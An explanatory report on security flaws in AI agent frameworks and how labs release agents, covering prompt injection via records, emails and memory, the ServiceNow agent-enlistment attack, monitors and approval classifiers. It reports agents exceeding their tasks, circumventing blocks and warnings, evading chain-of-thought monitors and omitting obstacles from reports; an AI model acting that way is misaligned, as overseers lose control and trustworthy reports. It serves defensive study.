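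In Claroty's *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, a podcast recorded after the conference, Tal gave larger totals of 21 reported findings and 12 CVEs. These probably cover the whole research project, which also included work on the internet company Cloudflare. Check Point sells protection for AI agents and chose which frameworks to study, so the totals can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are. But Tal said almost every framework his team examined had a very significant flaw, and most of the flaws were simple to fix, often because a check was missing. This suggests the frameworks' developers were missing well-understood mistakes in their own reviews.

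Some of the risk came from older software. CrewAI's developers used a PDF library to extract text from documents, and Tal thinks they did not realise that it also processed fonts, images and compressed data. He says the vulnerable code dated from 2005. Opening a document could therefore put an agent at risk even if the model followed none of the instructions in it.

Many earlier attacks on agents needed the agent to have a dangerous tool, but a flaw in the framework can affect an agent with no tools, hence the title *No Tools Required*. Tal also pointed out that attackers once had to find an exposed network service, whereas a public chatbot is designed to accept messages from strangers. Like David C, he advises developers to assume that prompt injection will succeed and to limit its effects. *The Runtime Is the Bug* supports this advice with Narek Maloyan and Dmitry Namiot's review of 78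 studies, in which attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 85% of the time. However, Porat's LangGraph combination did not need prompt injection, because ordinary input to the application was enough.

AI models can now find and fix many such flaws quickly. Tal said almost none of the projects he and Porat examined routinely used models this way, and he expects most of the important ones to take one to three years to start. He thinks the obstacle is that maintainers still have to give the process a lot of attention.

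### Microsoft's rewind flaw

The Microsoft Agent Framework flaw affected people who shared an agent. One user could insert harmful data into a checkpoint through prompt injection. If another user later rewound a session, the framework could load that data and run the attacker's code on the server.

Access control on the checkpoint store would not have prevented this attack on Microsoft's framework, because the framework itself saved the harmful data and was authorized to write there. The attacker only had to get the agent to save the data, whereas LangGraph's maintainers had assumed that an attacker would have to break into the store.

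Microsoft fixed the flaw before the framework's general release and paid Check Point a $10,000 bounty. Tal said Microsoft had reworked its entire serialization system. Checkpointing is optional, and two of the storage options save complex objects with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. By default, both options now accept only a set of basic data types and the framework's own types. Loading a checkpoint that contains any other type stops with an error unless developers have added that type to the allowed list.

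This default fails closed, so it is safer than LangGraph's optional strict mode. But according to a warning in the framework's code on GitHub, the restrictions "do not make untrusted checkpoints safe to load". A format that holds only data would remove more of the danger, but developers would have to convert their own objects to and from it.

Microsoft benefited from replacing its serialization before the framework's general release, when fewer people were likely to have checkpoints they needed to keep. LangGraph's developers had to make similar changes to software already in wide use.

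Microsoft did not issue a CVE because the framework was not generally available when Check Point reported the flaw. Previews are meant to expose such problems, and a flaw in one does not show that many companies were at risk. But people do run previews, and anyone who kept an old version would have no CVE to alert them. The lack of a CVE also makes it harder to count flaws across frameworks.

Cloudflare's response left some users in a similar position, according to Tal. He and Porat found two critical flaws in the software that isolates Cloudflare customers' programs from each other. An attacker could have used them to obtain other customers' secrets. Cloudflare confirmed the findings and paid bounties, but told the researchers that the project's policy was not to issue CVEs or advisories. Cloudflare could update its own servers, but developers can also download and run the software themselves.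 Tal said the release notes for the fixed version did not mention the flaws, so a developer who had stayed on a version from January would not know to replace it.

### Google's disputed report

Google's ADK included a developer assistant that could write files. Check Point found a way to use the assistant to run code and obtain credentials such as access keys. *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) adds that the assistant required no login by default and that ADK's command for deploying an agent to Google's cloud also put the assistant online.

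Google at first disputed that this was a bug. It later made changes, which Callahan calls a partial fix, and paid $3,133.70. It had not issued a CVE by 6 August. This account comes from The Register and Check Point, and *The Runtime Is the Bug* notes that no Google advisory confirms all of it.

Langflow's automatic login is usually defended as being meant for a developer's own computer. The same defence could apply here, but it is much less convincing if the framework's own deployment command makes the assistant available over the internet.

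### Harmful text in agent memory

Patching an unsafe loader does not stop the cross-session attacks in Chu's survey, because the harmful memory entry can be ordinary text. In that case, the loader works correctly and only the agent's own code runs.

The protections for checkpoints do little against this. An allowlist of data types will accept the entry because it is plain text, which is among the safest types. A digital signature would also pass verification, because it only confirms that the framework saved the entry.

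Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes a demonstration with an email assistant. Researchers injected an instruction through an email that stayed in the user's workspace as part of the assistant's long-term memory. While using the assistant normally, the user later asked for help with new messages, and it included private information and a copy of the instruction in them. The user then sent the messages to other people, whose assistants could also pick up the instruction.

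The high success rate in the MINJA experiment is only for planting such entries. *Agent-Fence*, by Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, includes memory in a security test covering 14 classes of attack. The test checks for unsafe sequences of actions as well as unsafe text, which suits memory attacks because a stored sentence may look harmless until the agent acts on it.

The main protections are provenance, expiry and user review. Provenance means recording where each memory entry came from. If the office assistant stores a memory that a supplier has changed its bank account, the framework should also record that this came from an invoice. It could then apply David C's rule and withdraw the payment tool whenever the assistant reads that entry. The framework has to attach this source label itself, since an injected instruction could make the model write a false one. Labels are easily lost when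 an agent condenses several conversations into one summary. The safest approach is to give the summary the trust level of its least trusted source, but an agent that reads a lot of outside material might soon have few memories it could act on.

Expiry deletes saved entries after a set time, which limits how long a harmful one can remain. It also deletes useful facts, and an agent that follows a harmful instruction may save it again each time. Expiry probably works best for information that goes out of date anyway, such as the details of a finished task.

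User review lets people see what an agent has stored and delete what they do not recognise. This works for a short list of personal preferences. It is much weaker for an agent that saves hundreds of entries, or one that a whole department shares, because nobody may be able to tell a false entry, such as a bank account number, from a real one.

Little evidence shows how well these protections work in practice, given the gap Chu found in the benchmarks. A developer who cannot wait for that evidence can leave memory out, as OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT agent.

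## Messages between agents: A2A, ServiceNow and Moltbook

An agent that keeps no memory can still receive a false bank account number in a message from another agent. Messages also carry requests, and the agent that receives one may have tools or data that the sender lacks. Developers have handled these risks very differently. Google's A2A protocol for messages between agents supported authentication from its launch, while Moltbook, a forum for agents, opened with a database that anyone could rewrite.

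### What the receiving agent needs to know

In the earlier example, an office assistant asks the accounts department's agent to pay a supplier's invoice. Before paying, the accounts agent needs to know who sent the request, whether anyone altered it on the way, and who authorized the assistant to make it.

A credential such as an access token can identify the sender. Encryption between the two machines stops outsiders from changing the message in transit, but a third agent that relays the message can still change it. A digital signature lets the receiver detect such a change. Authority is harder to establish. Even if the assistant has a valid credential, the accounts agent must also confirm that a particular employee asked for the payment and is allowed to approve that amount.

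A request can pass all of these checks and still be unsafe to carry out. Suppose a hidden line in the invoice makes the assistant replace the supplier's account number with an attacker's. The message still comes from the assistant, nobody has altered it, and the employee did ask for the payment. Authentication cannot detect the error because it occurred before the assistant wrote the message. The accounts agent also has to check the content, for instance by comparing the account number with the supplier's record, however trustworthy the sender is.

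### A2A at launch

Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies. MCP connects an agent to tools, whereas A2A lets agents pass whole tasks to each other, even if different companies built the agents. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hiring manager whose agent asks other agents to find candidates and run background checks.

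The manager's agent, called the client, first fetches the remote agent's "agent card", a file that lists its name, skills and network address and can include the sign-in method callers must use. The client obtains credentials separately and sends them with every request. The remote agent either replies at once or opens a task, which the client can follow or ask to cancel.

"Secure by default" was one of A2A's five design principles. At launch, A2A was meant to support the same authentication options as OpenAPI, a common format for describing web services. Google could offer this early because it reused existing web standards. A2A was for remote agents from the start, so it is a little unfair to contrast it with MCP, which added authorization later.

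Google released A2A as a draft and planned a production-ready version for later in 2025. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). By then Google had donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation.

Authorization, which determines what a caller may do after signing in, took longer than authentication. In an early introduction to the protocol, the A2A Project still only planned to add a formal way to include authorization schemes in agent cards. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, another early page, required remote agents to authenticate every request but left most permission decisions to each developer.

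### Signed agent cards

A client reads an agent card before it has any reason to trust the agent. The *Card Signing* documentation for AG2, a framework that supports A2A, explains that somebody who alters or replaces the card could redirect the client's requests to another machine, remove a login requirement, or advertise skills the agent does not have. An encrypted connection protects the card in transit, but it doesn't help if the client gets the card from a registry that an attacker has compromised.

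Version 1.0 includes rules for signing cards. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the publisher first puts the card into a standard form, with fixed spacing and field order, so that copies with the same content match exactly. The publisher then signs it with a private key. The client puts its own copy into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the content, the check fails.

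The signature can include the address where the client should look for the public key. An attacker could sign a fake card with their own key and give that key's address, so clients need to decide beforehand whose keys they accept. Even a signature from a trusted company only confirms who published the card and that nobody has changed it. The agent itself may still be badly built or follow injected instructions. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) therefore treat vetting as a separate need from standard protocols and agent registration.

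A2A's official SDKs provide functions for signing and checking cards, but developers have to connect them. In AG2, signing and checking are separate options, so a publisher can sign a card that no client checks.

### What A2A requires

The table draws on the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* and two guides to the protocol, AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) and specification.website's *A2A agent cards*.

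| Protection | Status in A2A |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connections | Required in production |
| Client checks the server's certificate | Recommended |
| Server authenticates every request | Required, using the methods it declares |
| Agent card declares a login method | Optional |
| Server checks the caller's access for each operation | Required |
| Separate permissions for each skill | Optional |
| Signed agent card | Optional |

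A2A requires servers to list only the tasks that a client may see. If a client requests a task that belongs to someone else, the server must return the same error as for a task that does not exist, so the client cannot use the error to find out which tasks exist. A missing ownership check like Langflow's would break this rule, but developers can still make that mistake when they implement A2A.

A2A requires a server to authenticate requests using the methods its card declares, but the card does not have to declare any. A remote agent that accepts requests from anyone therefore seems able to comply with A2A, as an open server can with MCP. Open access is reasonable for an agent that reports the weather but dangerous for one that pays invoices.

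Microsoft (2026) announced support for A2A version 1.0 in April and said developers could offer an internal agent to outside partners without rewriting it. But a developer may have given an internal agent loose permissions because nobody outside the company could reach it. Those permissions need another review before the agent accepts messages from partners.

Record-keeping is mostly recommended rather than required. Google's early page advises developers to trace requests from one agent to the next and keep audit records of sensitive actions. Without a trace, the accounts department may see that the assistant requested a payment but not which employee or document prompted it.

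### Acting for somebody else

A2A puts proof of identity in the web request that carries a message, not in the message itself. This is a sensible design because an injected instruction can make a message claim to come from the finance director but cannot change the credential sent with it.

However, the credential may identify only the program that made the request. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* describes a coordinator service that calls another agent for a user. Auth0, an identity company that worked with Google on A2A's authentication, listed several problems that the protocol needed to solve, including how to tell whether the user behind a client is authorized and how to limit an agent to the permissions its task needs.

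A2A still leaves much of this to developers. If the accounts agent checks only the office assistant's credential, any employee who can use the assistant may be able to get an invoice paid. A safer credential would name both the employee and the assistant, cover only this payment and expire soon afterwards. If the accounts agent passed part of the job to a third agent, it would need to give that agent narrower permissions than its own. A2A lets an agent pause a task when it needs further authorization, and Google's early page recommends that the client obtain the extra credentials outside the A2A exchange.

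### Agents that enlisted each other

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage IT requests and other internal work. Its AI product, Now Assist, lets agents find and enlist each other even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, found that a user with few permissions could exploit this.

One agent could enlist another only if three conditions held, and Now Assist met all of them by default. The language model had to support the feature, and both available models did. The agents had to belong to the same team, and Now Assist automatically grouped agents that a company published to the same chat channel. Each agent also had to be marked as discoverable, which happened automatically when it was published. AppOmni says users often did not realise that Now Assist had grouped their agents.

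In Costello's test, the low-privileged user put an instruction in a record. When an administrator later asked a harmless agent to process that record, the agent enlisted a more powerful one, which copied restricted data to where the first user could read it. In other tests, the agents gave a user administrator rights and emailed data out of the system. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during the main test.

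ServiceNow was a founding member of the A2A project, but A2A's authentication would not have stopped this attack, because the agents were all genuine. The attack worked because Now Assist agents, by default, had the permissions of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator. Under David C's rule, the agents would have had only the permissions of the record's author while processing the text, so they could not have opened the restricted data.

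ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello agreed that this was not a bug. He was alarmed because it was what he called "expected behavior" under certain default settings (The Hacker News, 2025).

ServiceNow's position has some merit, since companies buy these agents partly so they can work together, and administrators can restrict them. But many customers never deliberately chose to connect their agents, and ServiceNow could probably have made new agents undiscoverable by default without disrupting existing ones.

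AppOmni advises companies to require a person's approval before an agent uses a tool that changes records or sends email. Costello's attacks worked only when tools could run without approval. AppOmni also recommends small teams that contain only the agents needed for a task, so that a harmless agent cannot reach a powerful one. Small teams are the more reliable protection, because someone who approves dozens of actions a day may stop reading the requests. AppOmni's third suggestion is to watch for agents that stray from their original task, and it sells a product that does this.

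### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and comment, opened on 28 January 2026 and went viral within days. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and can connect to their email, files and chat apps. An agent on the forum could therefore have access to its owner's private data while reading posts from strangers.

On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the website's code contained a database key. Such a key is safe to publish if the database has row-level security, which controls the records each visitor can read or change, but Moltbook had not set this up.

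The database held access tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations contained keys for OpenAI's services, so Moltbook's mistake also put OpenAI accounts at risk. An outsider with a stolen token could post as somebody else's agent. Okta's *Agents run amok* gives the example of taking over a popular agent to promote a cryptocurrency scam.

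An outsider could edit an agent's existing posts without a token, adding a prompt injection that thousands of agents might read under the original author's name. Moltbook also could not tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person using a script. Wiz counted about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents, and its researcher Gal Nagli concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

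Moltbook's team responded quickly but needed four rounds of fixes.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 22:06 | Wiz reports the exposed database |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the records of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that outsiders can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks those changes |
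| 00:50 | Wiz finds more exposed records, including 29,631 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining records |

The last fix came just under three hours after Wiz's report. If the database had been open since launch, the exposure lasted about four days. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same problem independently, so malicious visitors may have found it too. Any OpenAI keys they copied would still have worked after the database was secured, until the owners replaced them.

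Moltbook ran the only copy of its software, so each fix protected all its users immediately. Langflow's fixes protected only the operators who installed them. But Moltbook's central database also meant that one missing setting exposed every user.

Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code. Wiz suggests that AI coding assistants should turn on row-level security by default when they set up this kind of database. This would help because people who build software without writing code are among the least likely to know the setting exists.

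### AutoGen Studio's local channel

Moltbook's flaws became known after the public had started using it. Microsoft's researchers found a set of flaws in AutoGen Studio, a visual tool for trying out teams of agents built with AutoGen, before the affected feature reached a stable release. Microsoft's *AutoGen Studio* page calls the tool a research prototype and warns against using it in production.

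The feature let software on a developer's computer ask AutoGen Studio to start an MCP server. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described three weaknesses in it. AutoGen Studio accepted connections that appeared to come from the same computer. It did not check for a login, even when the developer had turned logins on, because the general login check skipped this feature and the feature had no check of its own. It also ran any command it received without checking that the command would start an MCP server.

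Accepting only local connections blocks a malicious website that the developer opens in an ordinary browser. But if an agent on the same computer browses the web, the pages it loads can pass as local, so an attacker who got the agent to open a page could run programs on the developer's machine. MCP's stdio connection is less exposed because, unlike AutoGen Studio's channel, it is not open to other programs on the computer.

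The developers fixed the main version of the code on 11 March, 99 days before Microsoft published its account. AutoGen Studio now stores the command itself, rejects connections that do not match a session it has set up, and applies its normal login check. Microsoft also advises developers to run browsing agents under a separate user account or in a container, so that a hijacked agent does not have the developer's access.

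Microsoft reported no attacks and said the flawed feature had never been in a release on PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages. The Hacker News (2026), however, found it in two pre-release versions there, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. The stable version did not contain it, and Python's installer installs a pre-release only if the user asks for one. Microsoft's review therefore came early enough to protect most users, as it did with the rewind flaw in Microsoft Agent Framework.

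When The Hacker News published its report, both pre-release versions were still available, and PyPI had no corrected version. People who had installed either one had to install the fixed code from GitHub or keep AutoGen Studio separate from browsing agents. Those who relied on Microsoft's statement would have thought they had nothing to fix.

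## How AI labs release their own agents

Like Microsoft with AutoGen Studio, OpenAI and Anthropic have limited the early release of some of their agents. OpenAI left a risky feature out of ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic let only a small group try its browser agent. Both companies also publish how often attacks on their agents succeed, so outsiders can judge the risk to early users.

### ChatGPT agent without memory

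When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it could browse the web, run code and read a user's email or files through connected services. An attacker could therefore hide an instruction on a web page telling the agent to collect private information and send it to them. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations would have given the attacker more to steal, so OpenAI switched memory off for the agent, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes the agent's tests and safeguards.

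The test results help explain the caution. In a visual browser, the model resisted 78% of attempts to steal information already in the conversation and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the information first. Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, had resisted 80% and 75% when it ran on the o3 model. The new agent had more tools than Operator but was slightly easier to trick into leaking information. These figures are for the model alone, and filters and other safeguards also protected users.

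One of those safeguards kept the agent's code terminal from downloading much beyond images and certain datasets. The agent also asked the user before completing a purchase or sending an email. On sensitive sites such as banks, "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation, though a user could stay active without following what the agent was doing.

OpenAI wrote that it might revisit the memory decision but set no condition for doing so. ChatGPT's own memory has since grown and, depending on the user's plan and region, can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how users can review and remove what it has stored. It is unclear whether ChatGPT agent now uses this memory.

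Connected apps were also a risk in ordinary ChatGPT, where the security company Radware found a prompt injection flaw that could let an attacker steal data through them and keep access afterwards. OpenAI patched it on 16 December 2025, the same month connected apps left beta, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

OpenAI designed its later agents to remember a great deal. On 29 September 2026 it launched "dots", always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and follow up on recurring work by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a dot completed a series of related tasks in one lasting environment. What the dot was allowed to do often changed between tasks without anyone telling it. With five tasks between the first and the last, testers flagged 8.6%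 of runs for going moderately beyond the intended task, for example by carrying information into an unrelated job. With ten, they flagged 19.7%. None of the violations was severe, but they occurred without an attacker, which suggests that an agent that keeps its working context can leak information while trying to help.

### The Chrome pilot

In August 2025, Anthropic limited its pilot of Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in the user's browser, to 1,000 subscribers. Before the pilot, Anthropic tested the agent on 123 prompt injection cases while it acted without asking for approval. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Users could choose which websites the agent could reach, and it asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked some categories of high-risk sites.

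The developer Simon Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". Willison (2025) also noted that Anthropic did not recommend the autonomous mode in which it measured this rate, so most pilot users should have been safer. But his objection is sound for anyone who used that mode, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 11.2% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 70% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because real attempts are not independent and a model that resists one version of a trick may resist the next.

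In November 2025 Anthropic reported significant progress against an automated attacker that combined many known techniques. The agent, now called Claude in Chrome, has since become available on every paid plan. By then, every attack in the test Anthropic had developed around the time of the pilot failed against the newest models, so Anthropic replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional testers. The results below come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* and count only attacks that the model encountered.

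| Model and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 alone | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 alone | 3.8% |
| Opus 5 with current safeguards | 0% |
| Fable 5 with current safeguards | 0.3% |

The November 2025 safeguards hardly helped against these attacks. People who started using the agent around then were probably less protected than the results at the time suggested. Most of the later improvement came from training the model, and a new check on each action before it runs stopped nearly all the remaining attacks. Anthropic found that the attacks that still succeeded against Fable 5 were all in low-severity scenarios.

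Attack success rates for the same product can vary widely between tests. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in an internal OpenAI test, so about 0.2% succeeded. In an outside test with 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI reports an 8.5% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Gray Swan figure is a better guide to the risk from a determined attacker because it accounts for repeated attempts. Anthropic tells users that its configuration with Opus 4.8 keeps attack success below 0.08% in an internal test that combines known techniques. Because the tests differ, neither OpenAI figure can be compared with Anthropic's to decide which browser agent is safer.

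Prompt injection tests also miss ordinary software flaws. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that other browser extensions could trigger some of Claude for Chrome's built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail. The agent waited for a click but did not check that the click came from the user. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had told the agent to act without asking. A model that resisted every injected instruction would still have carried out these tasks, because the request seemed to come from its user.

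### Permission prompts and sandboxes

Coding agents need wider access than browser agents because they run commands on the developer's computer. Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By default, it required approval before every file change and command.

OpenAI's Codex CLI (unrelated to the older Codex model in the PAL experiments), released that April, relied more on isolation. On a Mac, a sandbox confined the agent's commands to the project folder and blocked their network access when the agent worked unattended. At first, Linux users had to set up their own container. Anthropic added a built-in sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025, eight months after the preview.

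A permission prompt works only if a person notices that a command is dangerous. A sandbox works without anyone watching, but it can't distinguish project files the user wanted deleted from those they wanted to keep. Sandboxing can also disrupt normal work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

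A prompt also has to appear before the risky action. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust it, but Check Point's researchers found two flaws that took effect before the developer had answered. CVE-2025-59536, published in October 2025, let a malicious project run its own code, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111. CVE-2026-21852, published in January 2026, could send the developer's Anthropic access key to an attacker, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65. Claude Code normally updates itself, so most developers did not have to do anything, unlike the operators of Langflow servers.

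### How closely people read the prompts

Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are harmless and ought to be approved, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Comparing commands with plans is more informative, because users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. They may well read plans because plans come up rarely and they can understand them, while a long session can produce dozens of requests to run commands.

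A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips the prompts entirely. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and Anthropic considers most of these rules practically equivalent to allowing any command. Simply counting prompts as a feature would therefore greatly overstate how much of the product's activity people oversee.

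The best evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

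The testers may have been careless because they worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs. A developer on a live system would presumably pay more attention. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, since it was about to replace the prompts. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half. The steady decline over a session is harder to explain by the setting.

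Anthropic's results support the cyber agencies' advice on human approval only when the agent asks rarely and about decisions the person can understand. The results are evidence against having the agent ask for approval of every action.

### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's alternative was auto mode, in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, makes most approval decisions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence the decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

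Anthropic released auto mode in stages. In March 2026 it was a preview for customers on Team plans, and an administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. It became the default for individual and Team plans on 14 August. Enterprise customers and developers who reach Claude through cloud providers still had to turn it on themselves, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

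Anthropic reported the classifier's errors when it released the preview. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. It missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real work for Anthropic's staff. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

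Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, far more than the people in the later experiment did. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both the classifier and a tired reviewer would have raised the total to just 943.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits.

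Two outside companies tested auto mode before it became the default. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The other company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, on commission from Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no approval step, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against the latest models. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so the test provides little evidence about how well auto mode's classifier works.

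OpenAI's agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. With Auto-review, 5.83% of attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, about 70% lower than the 19.03% success rate when the agent had full access. The test left out each company's own browser safeguards, and OpenAI updated Auto-review soon afterwards.

An automatic reviewer also depends on the agent accepting a refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting each run just after Auto-review had blocked an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something very similar, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But when the obstacle was an ordinary warning or an access error, Astra looked for a way past it in 19% of runs, and Sol did in 64%. OpenAI ran that test without its other safeguards and mainly in low-stakes situations.

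### What the labs monitor

Approval stops an action in advance, while monitoring looks for signs of trouble as the agent works. OpenAI expanded its internal monitoring in 2026 after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The incident centred on difficult problems from a test of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI first tightened its controls on training and testing, then added more when it realised that Astra might reach OpenAI's highest category of cyber risk. It paused internal work that did not meet the new rules until the work complied, much as Microsoft had halted Windows development for security work.

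The monitoring now covers all use of Astra models with tools inside OpenAI and can alert staff who have the power to stop the work. OpenAI added a similar system for all tool use by Astra outside the company, at "significant compute cost" (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Volunteer maintainers of an open-source framework could hardly afford this, and they usually cannot see what their users' agents do.

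These statements apply only to one family of models and only to work with tools, so they don't show how fully OpenAI monitors its older models or text-only conversations. OpenAI's staff noticed agents belonging to the same user communicating with each other inside Codex, but no measurement in the Astra card shows how often this happens.

Anthropic says that all of its staff's use of Claude Code defaults to auto mode, in which a classifier can block Claude's actions. Routine file reads and edits inside a project skip the classifier, which is reasonable because developers can undo edits to files under version control. Anthropic describes three internal incidents that the classifier prevented. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units, which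 would have destroyed training runs in progress.

A monitor that sees all of an agent's actions can still fail to recognise a bad one. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, is an important source of evidence, but Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. With dots, a sensitive monitor that saw the whole record of a run missed almost nothing, but the production system sometimes gave a problem too low a priority to alert the security team.

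GPT-6.2 Astra appears harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights tests in which the new model was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. It was also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz expects chain-of-thought monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most, though he accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts. Most of OpenAI's evidence on evasion comes from tests that instruct the model to evade, so it shows that the model can evade monitors, but not whether it normally does.

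### Who publishes safety tests

Most agent developers disclose little about safety testing. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents by researchers at several universities, found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Some of the other developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but customers cannot tell which ones did.

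Even labs that publish results sometimes do so late. OpenAI added prompt injection figures to its GPT-5.6 card in August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), though the model had been publicly available since July at the latest. In these tests, the model had few failures when attacks came directly through chat and more when they came through tools or outside content. The results for tools and outside content matter most to someone deciding whether to connect an agent to their email.

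### Who carries the risk

The labs' main argument for releasing agents early is that real use exposes weaknesses their own tests miss. Anthropic adds attacks it finds by monitoring real use to its training data, so a pilot with 1,000 people can help protect the much larger number who come later. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which the company uses automated attackers to find weaknesses in its browser after release and then patches them. Like Moltbook, the labs can update many safeguards for everyone at once.

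The claim that users carry the risk is still plausible. OpenAI warns users of ChatGPT agent that its safeguards "don't eliminate all risks" and tells them to monitor the agent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but in its own experiment, people who reviewed one command after another missed most of the dangerous ones. Relying on users to check an agent's work may be sensible for a few important decisions, but it is a poor substitute for safeguards.

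Limiting a pilot to volunteers reduces the number of people at risk, but some of those people never agreed to take part. A volunteer's inbox contains messages from colleagues, relatives and customers, and an attacker who steals it takes their information too.

Limiting features, as OpenAI did with memory, also protects these outsiders and users who ignore warnings, because an attacker cannot steal from a memory the agent cannot read. But the lab cannot learn how memory behaves in use until it releases the feature to somebody. A small pilot with memory switched on would be a reasonable next step. The Chrome agent is the better model for what should follow, since Anthropic widened access as attacks succeeded less often.

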